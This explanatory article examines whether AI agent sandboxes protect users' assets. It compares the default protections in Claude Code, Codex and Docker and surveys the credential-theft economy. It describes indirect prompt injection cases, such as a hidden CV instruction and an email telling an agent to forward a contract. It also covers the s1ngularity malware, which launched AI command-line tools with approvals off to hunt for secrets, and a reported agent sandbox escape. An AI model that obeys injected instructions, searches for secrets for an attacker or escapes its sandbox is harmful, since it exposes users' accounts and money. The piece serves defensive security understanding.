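# Do AI agent sandboxes protect the assets users care about?

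## What is an agent sandbox, and what does it mean to protect an asset?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a user's behalf through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email connection. An agent sandbox is an enforced boundary around the agent, or around the commands it runs, that limits the files, processes and network addresses they can reach. The host is the machine the sandbox runs on. The user can lose a mailbox even if the sandbox keeps the host undamaged, because the mailbox is stored on a mail provider's servers and the user gave the agent access to it.

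People grant this kind of access because an agent can't do much without it. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines, needs local files, plugins and the login details for the user's accounts before it can act for anyone. Companies grant access for the same reason. *How we contain Claude across products*, a post from Claude's maker, Anthropic, splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but each new grant of access increases the damage one could do.

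Engineers build sandboxes to limit the damage an agent can do. An asset is anything whose theft, misuse, alteration or loss would harm the user, including accounts, money and reputation as well as files. Whether a sandbox limits the damage a user would mind depends on where the user's assets are.

### How an agent works

Pirch and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In their example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime, a program around the model, collects the request, the chat history, any stored notes (such as the user's home town) and a description of each available tool. It joins these into one list of messages and sends it to the model.

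The model sends back text. If the text contains a tool request, here for a weather lookup, the runtime runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. On the next pass, the model's output contains a request for the spreadsheet tool. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when the number of steps reaches a limit.

The model never accesses files or the network directly. It produces text, and the runtime turns some of that text into actions, so a control outside the model can block an action whatever the model has written. Tool results are added to the same list as the user's request. If the weather service returned an instruction to email out the user's address book, it would appear a few lines below the request about the spreadsheet.

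### Why prompt injection works

Prompt injection is text that makes the agent reading it follow someone else's instructions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, in which the person typing to the model is the attacker, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants the text in a web page, document or email that the agent later processes. The indirect form matters more here because the user is the victim and may never see the text.

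Telephone networks once had the same problem. They carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. Schneier (2024) writes in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that the fix was to move the commands to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers can now prevent this with queries that fix the command in advance and treat whatever the visitor types as data.

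Language models have no such second channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter sees the CV as data and the scoring rule as an instruction, but the model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

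Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that label it as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and by training the model to rank these sources. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models internally rely on these tags to tell the sources apart. The researchers trained a classifier on a model's internal activity, using identical passages in different tags so that it could learn only the effect of the tag, and then ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening. In a small open model from OpenAI, the classifier's scores depended almost entirely on the style of the text rather than the tags. Passages written in the style of the model's reasoning registered as its own reasoning with a score of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with the tags removed, and 85% when the tags wrongly marked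 them as the user's words.

The same measure predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% when the model confused the roles least to 70% when it confused them most.

Newer models resist prompt injection far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against a Claude model from the summer of 2026 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model. Anthropic listed prompt injection as the area of largest improvement in its agent safety tests. But *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of the software security group OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem" that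 June.

These two positions differ less than they seem to. An attack that works 2% of the time will probably fail against any one person, but an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of inboxes for free will probably rob someone. Lower success rates make losses less frequent but don't reduce the size of each loss. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic similarly concludes that training, system prompts and classifiers influence what a model does but cannot guarantee it, so the hard limit has to come from the environment around the model.

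### What operating systems separate, and what they leave open

Agent sandboxes mostly borrow their methods of isolation from operating systems, which developed them when computers were too expensive for one person. In the 1960s and 1970s, many customers shared one machine, and each had reason to fear the others. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the standard account from 1975, describes a simple way to keep their programs apart. A hardware register holds the lowest memory address a program may use and the number of locations beyond it that the program may use. The hardware checks every memory reference against these two numbers, and only a supervisor program can change them. With similar rules for disks and terminals, each customer gets what amounts to a private computer.

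Modern systems inherited this design. They give each running program its own memory, and they attach permissions on files to user accounts. On a laptop with one owner, though, the second wall has nobody on the other side of it. Every program the owner starts runs with the owner's authority, and on a traditional desktop system it can generally open whatever the owner can open. (Phones are stricter: an app has to ask before it can use certain features or data.)

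Randall Munroe's xkcd comic *Authorization* (2013) illustrates this with a diagram of a laptop's user account connected to Dropbox, Gmail, PayPal, Facebook and a bank, with a heavily spiked administrator account underneath. According to the caption, someone who steals the laptop while its owner is logged in can read the owner's email, take their money and impersonate them to friends, "but at least they can't install drivers without my permission."

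The fan wiki page explain xkcd's *1200* contains the fair objection that the administrator password also hinders malware that would stay on the machine and record passwords, and that a system-level break-in on a shared server exposes every user. The spikes in the comic therefore do protect something, but they don't surround the bank account.

An agent sandbox separates one program from everything else that belongs to the same user, which the desktop did not do. With suitable settings, it stops a command that the agent runs from reading the family photos or the tax folder. But the user's Gmail, PayPal and bank accounts are not on the laptop. A program gets into them with a credential, which is a secret that proves identity or authority, such as a password, an API key (in effect a password for programs) or an access token.

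Browsers hold many session tokens, credentials that keep a user logged in without a new password check. These tokens are often stored as cookies, and a website will usually treat anyone who presents a copy of one as the user. Credentials also differ in scope, the set of actions they allow. A token for a code-hosting service might permit reading one project or deleting all of them, and the two kinds can look alike to the person pasting them into a settings page.

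### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Scope is a modern way to apply Saltzer and Schroeder's old principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. In their airline example, a reservation clerk can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but is not authorized to print the full passenger list. For agents, Pirch and colleagues suggest that a weather add-on should have no access to private email.

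The rule limits the damage from a mistake, but a program can still cause damage with a privilege it needs. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable form) at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also tell it which file to use for their debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

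The customer never had permission to write to the billing file. The compiler did, and it used that permission on the customer's behalf because it held authority from two parties and had no way to specify whose authority it was using. Restricting the compiler to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but the customer could still have destroyed the statistics.

Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and authorise its use. The compiler would write the debugging output with the customer's ticket and the statistics with its own. A customer without a ticket for the billing file could not damage it.

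An agent is a deputy of this kind, but more easily confused. It acts with the user's authority and reads text from strangers. David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should reduce the risk and limit the impact instead of expecting a cure. Krebs (2026) quotes a security blog that called a January 2026 attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, the supply-chain version of the confused deputy. The attacker posted an issue (a public report to a software project) whose title contained an instruction to install a package. After exploiting several further weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official update.

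### Two ways to start a threat model

In a hypothetical example, a freelance developer has an agent on her laptop. It runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in a sandbox, where they can write only to her project folder and contact only the network destinations on an allowlist. The agent also reads and sends email from her work address, which is a granted account, meaning one she has deliberately connected. It holds a token for the service that hosts her clients' code, and it uses a browser logged in to a shop and to her bank.

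A threat model is an analysis of what could go wrong with a system and who might cause it. One way to build it is to start from the boundaries an attacker might cross. Pirch and colleagues do this for agents, drawing boundaries at the network, around the runtime's core and at the file system. Applied to the developer's shell, this method yields good, testable questions about whether a command can write outside the project folder or reach an address that is not on the allowlist. By this standard, the sandbox works if a command can do neither.

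An asset-centred threat model starts with a list of what she could lose: her correspondence, her clients' code, the money in the bank, the shop account, and her standing with the people who hire her. The next step is to list the ways each could be harmed, and only then the controls. Suppose an email contains hidden text telling the agent to forward a client's contract to an unknown address. She has allowed the agent to read and send mail, so it can forward the contract without any command leaving the project folder or any program contacting a forbidden address. Under the first analysis, this is not a breach. Under the asset-centred model, it is a harm because the contract is one of the listed assets.

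Boundaries have a large advantage over lists of assets because engineers can test them. A list of assets is never finished, and some assets, above all reputation, have no boundary to guard. Saltzer and Schroeder described security as preventing all unauthorised use, a negative requirement that is hard to prove, and warned that a narrow concentration on mechanisms "may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole". They thought this danger was greatest with mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat. A flawless sandbox around the developer's shell would be an example if it led her to stop worrying about her mail.

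### Theft and misuse

An attacker can steal the developer's code-hosting token or misuse it through the agent. Stealing it is a form of exfiltration, the unauthorised sending of data out of the place where it is held. The attacker copies the token and can then use it from another machine until it expires or the developer cancels it. In misuse, the token stays where it is and the agent uses it for the attacker, for example to delete a project or add a line to a client's program.

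Theft and misuse need different defences. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument for hard boundaries, which is that credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leave it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected path. This is correct, but it addresses only theft. Hardy's compiler was a case of pure misuse, in which the billing records were lost even though the customer obtained no secret. For agents, David C says the possible impact is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

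Misuse is more limited than theft because it lasts only as long as the agent stays deceived or keeps meeting the planted text, and the attacker can use the token only through the agent's tools. But misuse can be harder to detect afterwards, because the service receives the usual token from the usual machine. It can also lead to exfiltration even when no credential is stolen. The agent that forwards the contract has misused its access to the mailbox and given the contract to a stranger without revealing the password. If the developer keeps her code-hosting token outside the sandbox and lets the agent use it from there, the token is much harder to steal, but a deceived agent can still delete her client's project if the token's scope allows it.

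## What do today's sandboxes protect by default?

The freelance developer's sandbox let commands write only to her project folder and contact only the addresses on a list. Widely used products come close to this, but with some gaps she might not expect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has its sandbox off by default. Even with it on, commands can read nearly every file on her laptop, as they can in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Docker Sandboxes, which run the whole agent in a small virtual machine, hide most of those files but give the agent unrestricted access to the project folder. None of the three puts a boundary around her email account.

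### How an operating system confines a command

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel either carries out the request or returns an error. A sandbox gives the kernel extra rules to check when a request comes from a particular program.

On macOS the tool for this is Seatbelt. The agent's software starts each command with a profile, a list of rules such as one that allows writes only inside a certain folder. If the command tries to write anywhere else, the kernel blocks the write.

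Linux offers several tools that developers often combine. Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the file system, in which some folders are writable, some are read-only and some don't appear. It can also give the command a private network with no connection to the real one. Landlock is closer to Seatbelt. A program uses it to give up access to certain files before starting an untrusted command, and the command can't get that access back. Seccomp blocks selected kinds of request to the kernel. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex uses bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux and keeps Landlock as a fallback.

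Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that these limits also apply to every process a command starts, so a command can't escape them by starting another. If the developer's agent installs a package and the package runs its own script, the script is under the same limits.

According to Wiesen's account, the first Windows version of the Codex sandbox enforced its limits on file writes but not on network access. Windows allowed a write only if both the user and a special sandbox identity had access to the folder. For the network, the sandbox relied on settings that pointed ordinary tools at a dead address, so any program that ignored the settings could still connect. Windows Firewall could enforce a block, but not for one particular run of a program such as Python. The team therefore created separate user accounts for Codex's commands and applied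 the firewall rule to one of them.

### Containers and small virtual machines

A container gives a group of programs its own files, process list and network, but the programs still use the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel. A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the usual parts removed so it starts quickly.

In *SideKernel*, which presents a new microVM sandbox for Macs, Prasakis (2026) sorts most sandboxes by whether they share the host's kernel. If a sandbox shares it, a flaw in that kernel may give an attacker the whole machine. In a microVM, an attacker who controls the inner kernel still has to break through the host program that runs the virtual machine. Prasakis therefore considers containers weaker than microVMs, but leaves open how Seatbelt compares because that depends on the type of attack.

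I suspect the more important difference for the developer is what the command can see at the start, which would be easy to miss in such a comparison.

A command under Seatbelt can open any of the user's files unless someone has written a rule blocking that file, so a forgotten rule leaves a file exposed. A microVM starts with none of the user's files, and the user shares the ones the job needs. If they forget one, the only result is an error.

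Wiesen's team considered running Codex in the disposable virtual machine that comes with some editions of Windows. They rejected it partly because that machine starts empty, and Codex needs to work with the user's actual project, tools and settings.

### How a proxy checks a destination

An agent with no network access can't download packages or libraries, so most products let commands reach some destinations. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, checks whether a destination is allowed.

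Anthropic's October 2026 documentation describes the process for Claude Code. A sandboxed command has no direct route to the network. When the developer's agent runs a command to download a package from registry.npmjs.org, a setting directs the download tool to a proxy on the same laptop but outside the sandbox. The tool sends the hostname to the proxy, which checks it against lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name is allowed, the proxy looks up its numeric address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to the laptop itself or to certain other local addresses. Otherwise, it connects and relays the traffic.

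Claude Code's allowlist of hosts starts empty. When a command needs a new host, Claude Code normally prompts the user, who can allow it for the session or permanently. A tool that ignores the proxy setting can't connect, because there is no other route. The first Windows version of Codex lacked this block.

By default, the proxy checks only the name of the destination. It doesn't decrypt the traffic it relays, so an agent can still send a file to a destination the user has allowed.

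### Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and the developer has to turn it on with a command or a line in a settings file. It works on macOS, Linux and the Linux environment inside Windows, but not on Windows itself. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. The developer can change a setting to make Claude Code exit instead.

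With the sandbox on, commands can write to the working directory, a temporary folder and any folders she has added. Even there, the sandbox blocks changes to some files, including Claude Code's own settings, the scripts that run when a terminal opens, and Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone uses Git, a version-control program). A command that could edit these files could use them to run code later, outside the sandbox.

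By default, sandboxed commands can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories, and Anthropic notes that this includes credential files. There is "no built-in credential deny list", so the sandbox hides only the files and variables that the user names. If the developer keeps an SSH key (a file that logs her in to other machines) in the usual folder, any command the agent runs can read it. She can use a setting to block reads outside her working directories, or have the sandbox show commands a placeholder instead of the real secret, but she has to know that the default doesn't protect the key.

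The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so a sandbox rule that hides a file from commands doesn't hide it from the file-reading tool. MCP servers, the programs that connect an agent to services such as email, also run outside the sandbox, and those on her laptop can access everything she can. When Claude controls the screen, it uses her real desktop, with a permission prompt for each application.

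She could put all these local programs behind one boundary by running Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine. In a comparison of the options, Anthropic recommends this for unattended work and considers the command sandbox insufficient on its own. It adds that any approach with network access can still leak what the agent can read. Whichever boundary she chooses, the files Claude reads go to Anthropic or another model provider, because the model has to process them.

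These documents are much more careful than Anthropic's earlier account. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) claimed that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated, and cannot impact overall user security," so a compromised Claude Code could not, for example, steal a user's SSH keys. The page still contains drafting placeholders, so its wording may not have been closely reviewed. The October 2026 documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary". The limitations it lists include uninspected encrypted traffic, overly broad allowed domains and write permissions, and optional settings that let commands reach system services or control other applications.

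The claim about SSH keys is partly right. An injected command can read the key under the default settings, but it can't send the key to an unknown server unless someone approves the connection. This network restriction is the key's only protection. The claim about overall user security is wrong for anyone who has connected a mailbox, as the example of the forwarded contract showed.

### Codex

According to OpenAI, Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. Its default settings therefore protect users from the agent's commands better than Claude Code's do.

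According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's local defaults let commands write in the workspace, which is the current folder plus temporary folders, but block network access. Codex asks the user before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. Inside the workspace, the Git folder and Codex's settings folder are read-only. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of a permissions page from September 2026, describes the same default mode.

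Codex also has a web search tool, which works even though commands have no network access. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to plant text on a page and have the agent read it soon afterward, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

Codex's default for reads is much like Claude Code's. Wiesen writes that Codex can read "files almost anywhere", and his team worked to preserve this on Windows, where the new sandbox accounts could not at first open the user's files. The access is broad because a coding agent needs compilers, libraries and settings from all over the machine, but it also lets the agent read the tax folder. Users can write a profile that denies reads outside the workspace, except for the files that common tools need.

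The network default is strict, but if the developer enables network access for commands and changes nothing else, those commands can connect to any destination. To limit them to an allowlist, she has to also turn on the network proxy, which is off by default. In Claude Code, approving a new host normally allows connections only to that host.

Like Claude Code's sandbox boundary, Codex's applies to commands. OpenAI says that app connectors, MCP servers, browser use and computer use have their own controls. Codex always requires approval for actions that a connector labels as destructive, so this protection depends on the connector's label.

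The cloud version of Codex has stricter defaults. It runs in a container on OpenAI's machines and divides each job into two phases. During setup, the container has network access and any secrets the user has configured, so it can install what the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline. A prompt-injected agent in the second phase can't read those secrets, and it can't send the code anywhere unless the user has enabled internet access. Claude Code's cloud sessions instead run in a virtual machine with a default allowlist, and a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the machine.

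### Docker Sandboxes

Docker, known for its container software, offers microVM sandboxes for running agents such as Claude Code or Codex on the user's own machine.

Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that each sandbox has its own Linux kernel and that programs inside it can't see the host's processes or files, except for what the user shares.

The standard command to start Claude mainly shares the current folder with the sandbox. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, the agent has administrator rights inside the virtual machine and can install any software there. Deleting the sandbox deletes everything it installed. By default, the agent can't reach the developer's tax folder, photos or SSH key files.

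A Docker sandbox contains no credentials unless the user supplies them. If the user puts them in Docker's secret store, a proxy on the host adds them to outgoing requests, and the agent can't read them. SSH keys are a partial exception. Many developers run a small program that holds their keys and signs login requests, and Docker lets the sandbox use that program by default. The agent can then log in with the keys, although it can't steal them this way.

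Docker's sandbox protects the project folder less than Claude Code and Codex do. The agent can read, change or delete anything in the folder, including the Git hooks that the other two make read-only and the .env files where many projects keep passwords. Docker warns that some project files run on the host when the user commits, builds or opens the project, and advises treating the agent's changes like those from an untrusted contributor. An optional mode gives the agent a private copy of the repository, which stops it from changing the original but not from reading the .env files.

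Docker's *Local policy* describes three network settings, from which the user chooses before the first run. "Open" allows everything, "Locked Down" blocks everything, and "Balanced", which the menu highlights, blocks everything except an allowlist of AI providers, package managers, code hosts and common cloud services. Docker notes that some entries on this list are broad, such as one for Google's APIs that covers many services besides AI.

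Other products isolate the machine strongly but leave the network open by default. E2B, which hosts microVMs for agents, enables internet access by default. Vercel's sandbox has an unrestricted network policy unless the customer changes it, and Docker applies the Open policy by default to its cloud sandboxes. A separate kernel doesn't stop files from leaving over an unrestricted connection.

### The boundary around the host and the boundary around data

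Prasakis distinguishes between a sandbox's south and north boundaries. The south boundary lies between the sandbox and the host, and protects the host from malware and from having its files deleted or altered. The north boundary lies between the sandbox and every other machine. It protects the data inside the sandbox from exfiltration, and protects outsiders from an agent that has turned hostile. A microVM with unrestricted internet access has a strong south boundary and almost no north boundary.

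The user's online accounts don't fit well into either category. The developer's mailbox, for example, isn't on the host, and it isn't data she has placed in the sandbox.

The table shows how each product's defaults apply to her assets. The Claude Code entries apply if she has turned the sandbox on, and the Docker entries apply if she has accepted the Balanced network setting.

| Asset | Claude Code | Codex on a laptop | Docker Sandboxes |
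|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system and installed programs | Commands can't change them | Commands can't change them | Out of reach |
| Tax folder and family photos | Commands can read them but not change or delete them | Commands can read them but not change or delete them | Out of reach |
| SSH keys outside the project | Readable | Readable | Not readable, but the agent may be able to log in with them |
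| Clients' code in the project folder | Open to reading, changes and deletion, except for some protected files | Open to reading, changes and deletion, except for the Git folder and some settings | Open to reading, changes and deletion, Git hooks included |
| Data a command tries to send to an unknown address | Prompt for each new host | Network off, prompt before use | Blocked |
| Clients' code on the hosting service | Exposed if a command has the token and she approves the host | Exposed if a command has the token and she approves network access | Exposed if she supplies a token, since common code hosts are on the allowlist |
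| Work email connected to the agent | Outside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox |
| Shop and bank in a logged-in browser | Outside the sandbox if Claude controls the screen | Outside the sandbox if Codex controls the browser | Out of reach, unless a connected tool controls the browser |
| Standing with clients | No specific protection | No specific protection | No specific protection |

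The protections in the upper rows are valuable. Suppose a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake leads the agent to install a package that contains malicious code. Without a sandbox, the code could install itself permanently, delete her photos and send her SSH key to its author. By default, any of these three sandboxes prevents all of this unless she approves a step that lets the code out. Anthropic points out that the operating system enforces the boundary even if a command does more than its name suggests.

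Limits on deletion help even when there is no attacker. An agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder can destroy the current project but not the rest of the disk. A developer who commits often and keeps a copy elsewhere can usually recover the project.

Sandboxes have also been breached. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that escaped from one, and *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw in another.

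But the lower rows would look the same if every sandbox worked perfectly.

### How many people use a sandbox

This protection depends on people using a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used AI coding agents. Among those agent users, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Of those who had never used one, 21 had never considered it and 9 thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. People who had tried sandboxes complained most often about setting everything up from scratch and getting network connections to work.

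Prasakis used a convenience sample drawn from professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis expects the real rate to be well below 38.2% and treats the results as informal signals.

The survey may also err in the other direction, because some people it counts as unprotected probably did have a sandbox. The tools respondents named were mostly separate products, such as Docker Sandboxes or a full virtual machine. Seven of the 35 who had "never" used a sandbox gave as a reason that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient, and 26 of the 68 agent users ran Codex, which turns its sandbox on automatically. However, 59 of the 68 used Claude Code, where users have to turn on the built-in sandbox themselves.

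## What do attackers want from a person who uses an agent?

Most attackers want money. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), a survey of online crime by the EU's police agency, calls financial gain the dominant motive for cyber-attacks. The freelance developer keeps no money on her laptop, but it holds passwords, keys and session tokens that open her accounts elsewhere. Criminals buy and sell such credentials in bulk. Using an agent puts more credentials on the laptop, because the agent needs its own.

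### How the trade in stolen credentials works

An infostealer is malware that copies credentials and other useful data from a device and sends them to whoever is running it. Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025) describes a trade in which some people rent out infostealers and others pay to use them. The customers infect victims' machines through phishing, spam or malicious advertisements, often with the help of other hired services. The stolen data is known as a log and may include passwords, cookies, browsing history and personal data. The thief can sell logs unsorted or pick out the valuable logins first, and Europol thinks some criminals probably specialise in this sorting.

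Groups that deal in logs charge tens to hundreds of dollars for subscriptions that last from a week to a year. The price of access to a company's network varies with the company's size, revenue and location and with how much the buyer would control, and sellers sometimes auction the access. Buyers include fraudsters, ransomware gangs and brokers who resell the access. A seller can sell the same data many times, so several buyers may attack the same victim, and the person who empties the developer's account may not be the one who stole the data from her laptop.

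A copied session token gets an attacker past a second factor as well as a password. If the developer logs in to her email with a password and a code from her phone, the mail service checks both before it gives her browser a cookie, so anyone who copies the cookie starts from the point after both checks. Europol notes that these cookies often stay valid for a long time, even if the user isn't using the site. (Some services now tie a session to one device, which makes a copied cookie much less useful.)

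### What the figures count

No single dataset measures what people like the developer lose. Security companies count stolen credentials, Verizon counts breaches of organisations, and the FBI counts complaints from victims.

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 7.4 million infected devices and 1.7 billion stolen credentials in the first half of 2026, or about 230 credentials per device. Flashpoint monitors the markets and chat channels where criminals trade logs of stolen data, so its figures measure what thieves collected, and most of those credentials may never have been used. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months* reports that the number of infected devices rose 27% from the previous six months, though some of that rise could come from better monitoring.

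Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between October 2024 and November 2025. A case counts only if an unauthorised party definitely obtained an organisation's data, so a theft from a freelancer's bank account would probably not appear. Leaving aside staff errors and insider misuse, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches and with stolen credentials in 13%. The 13% understates the role of credentials because it covers only how attackers first got in. Passwork, which makes a password manager, points out that Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches.

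The best evidence on money comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Victims filed just over a million complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion. Investment fraud accounted for the largest share, $8.6 billion. Better control of credentials would do little to prevent it, because criminals persuade victims to send the money themselves. Business email compromise, in which criminals use hacked or faked messages to redirect payments, was second at $3.05 billion across 24,768 complaints, an average of about $123,000 per complaint.

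Reported losses from ransomware and other malware were much smaller, at $32 million and $19 million. But the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so a theft that began with an infostealer and ended with a false invoice may well appear as email compromise. The ransomware total also leaves out lost business and the cost of repairs. Another 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, mention AI. That label covers any reference to AI, and these numbers don't measure how often attackers stole from people through an agent.

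### Why email ranks so high

Many websites let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. An attacker who controls the developer's mailbox can request these links for her other accounts, and her old messages reveal which accounts she has. A second factor may still stop the attacker, unless its codes also arrive by email. If her agent can read her mail, a successful prompt injection could expose the links without anyone stealing her mailbox password.

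An attacker with access to the mailbox can also write as its owner. In March 2025 an elderly buyer in Missouri was about to complete a property purchase when they received an email, apparently from the company handling the sale, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI contacted the banks in time to freeze the money. Its figures for this crime don't separate hacked mailboxes from lookalike addresses, so they don't measure how much a real mailbox is worth to a thief.

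An attacker could profit from access to the developer's email account by finding a conversation about an unpaid invoice and replying with new bank details. The client would see the right address, the right amount and the whole earlier exchange. An attacker could also trick an agent that has permission to send email into sending the same reply.

### Code-publishing and cloud tokens

An attacker who obtains a token for publishing software can reach everyone who installs that software. In August 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in an automated workflow used by Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects that, according to Snyk, has millions of weekly downloads. They obtained the token that publishes Nx's packages and released versions containing malware. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, reports that these versions stayed available for just over five hours. The malware stole cryptocurrency wallets,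 SSH keys, tokens for GitHub (a code-hosting service) and npm (the main registry of JavaScript packages), and other secrets.

When a developer installed the package, the malware ran and checked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* shows that it started any of these tools it found with approval prompts switched off, and instructed them to search the machine's files. According to the blogger kfchou in *s1ngularity*, some tools refused but many complied.

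BeyondMachines reports that Wiz's researchers counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 leaked files. The malware had posted them in thousands of public GitHub repositories.

Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way. The tools gave the attackers no new access, because the malware was already running with the developer's permissions and could open any file the agent could. The agent was probably just convenient, since the attackers could describe what they wanted instead of writing code to find every kind of secret. The approval prompts didn't stop the attackers because any program running as the user can start the agent without them.

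A Docker sandbox would have kept the malware away from the freelance developer's SSH keys and wallets if her agent had installed Nx inside it, but not if she had run the install command herself in an ordinary terminal.

Many victims could have limited the damage by cancelling their tokens, as Snyk advised, but some didn't. Datadog Security Labs reports that three weeks later attackers, believed to be the same group, used tokens that were still active to break into more npm projects and spread a worm called Shai-Hulud. The attackers also made private repositories public. If someone stole the developer's code-hosting token, they could expose her clients in the same way, and their customers too if the token lets her change the clients' code. With a stolen cloud token, an attacker can access a company's stored data or run up a large computing bill.

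### Payments, private data and reputation

Criminals can also steal money directly. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, or roughly $77,000 per complaint. One takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts, which makes it hard for banks to catch them all. Logins for online shops are worth less individually, but Europol lists them and stolen card details among the goods that fraudsters trade most. Thieves often turn stolen cards into prepaid ones.

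Private data is valuable to an attacker even when it doesn't give access to an account, because the attacker can threaten to publish it. Ransomware gangs once relied mainly on locking a victim's files and charging to unlock them. Companies have become better at recovering lost files, and Europol finds that many are now more willing to pay to prevent a leak. A freelancer who holds clients' contracts and unreleased code could face the same demand, and so could her clients.

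Private individuals also face this kind of extortion. In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate images. Victims who gave their age reported losses of about $44 million, which is small compared with losses from email fraud, but money is a poor measure of the harm. The criminals usually get the images by deceiving the victim rather than breaking into an account. An agent that can search a person's photos and messages could give them another way to get these images.

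Most thieves would use the developer's reputation to get something else. Her clients trust her, so they would act on a message from her address, and each fraudulent message that works reduces that trust.

### What attackers can take from an agent

An agent that manages several accounts keeps the credentials for them, often in one place. In March 2026, Krebs on Security reported that some users of the agent OpenClaw had left its management console, a web page for controlling the agent, open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found that a misconfigured console let outsiders read the agent's whole configuration file, including every credential the agent used. A quick search found hundreds of servers exposed this way.

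According to O'Reilly, an intruder could then download months of private messages and attachments from every connected service, write to the owner's contacts, and send data out through the agent's usual connections, where it would look like normal traffic. They could also change what the owner saw, for example by hiding certain messages. A thief with one stolen password could not do all of this. O'Reilly showed that the consoles were open, but not that criminals had used them. Requiring a login or blocking connections from the internet would have prevented this access, but a sandbox around the agent's commands would not, because the credentials were in the agent's own settings.

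There is one documented theft of an agent's settings. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, found that malware had copied a victim's OpenClaw files, and The Hacker News (2026) reported the discovery in February. The files included a token for connecting to the agent, a private key that identified the victim's device, and the agent's notes about its owner. The thief could use the token to connect remotely only if the agent accepted outside connections. Hudson Rock says the notes probably contained private messages and calendar entries, but doesn't quote any.

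The malware stole the agent's folder during a broad search for certain file extensions and folder names, and did not target OpenClaw specifically. Hudson Rock expected infostealers to gain dedicated features for stealing agents' files, as they already have for Chrome and Telegram.

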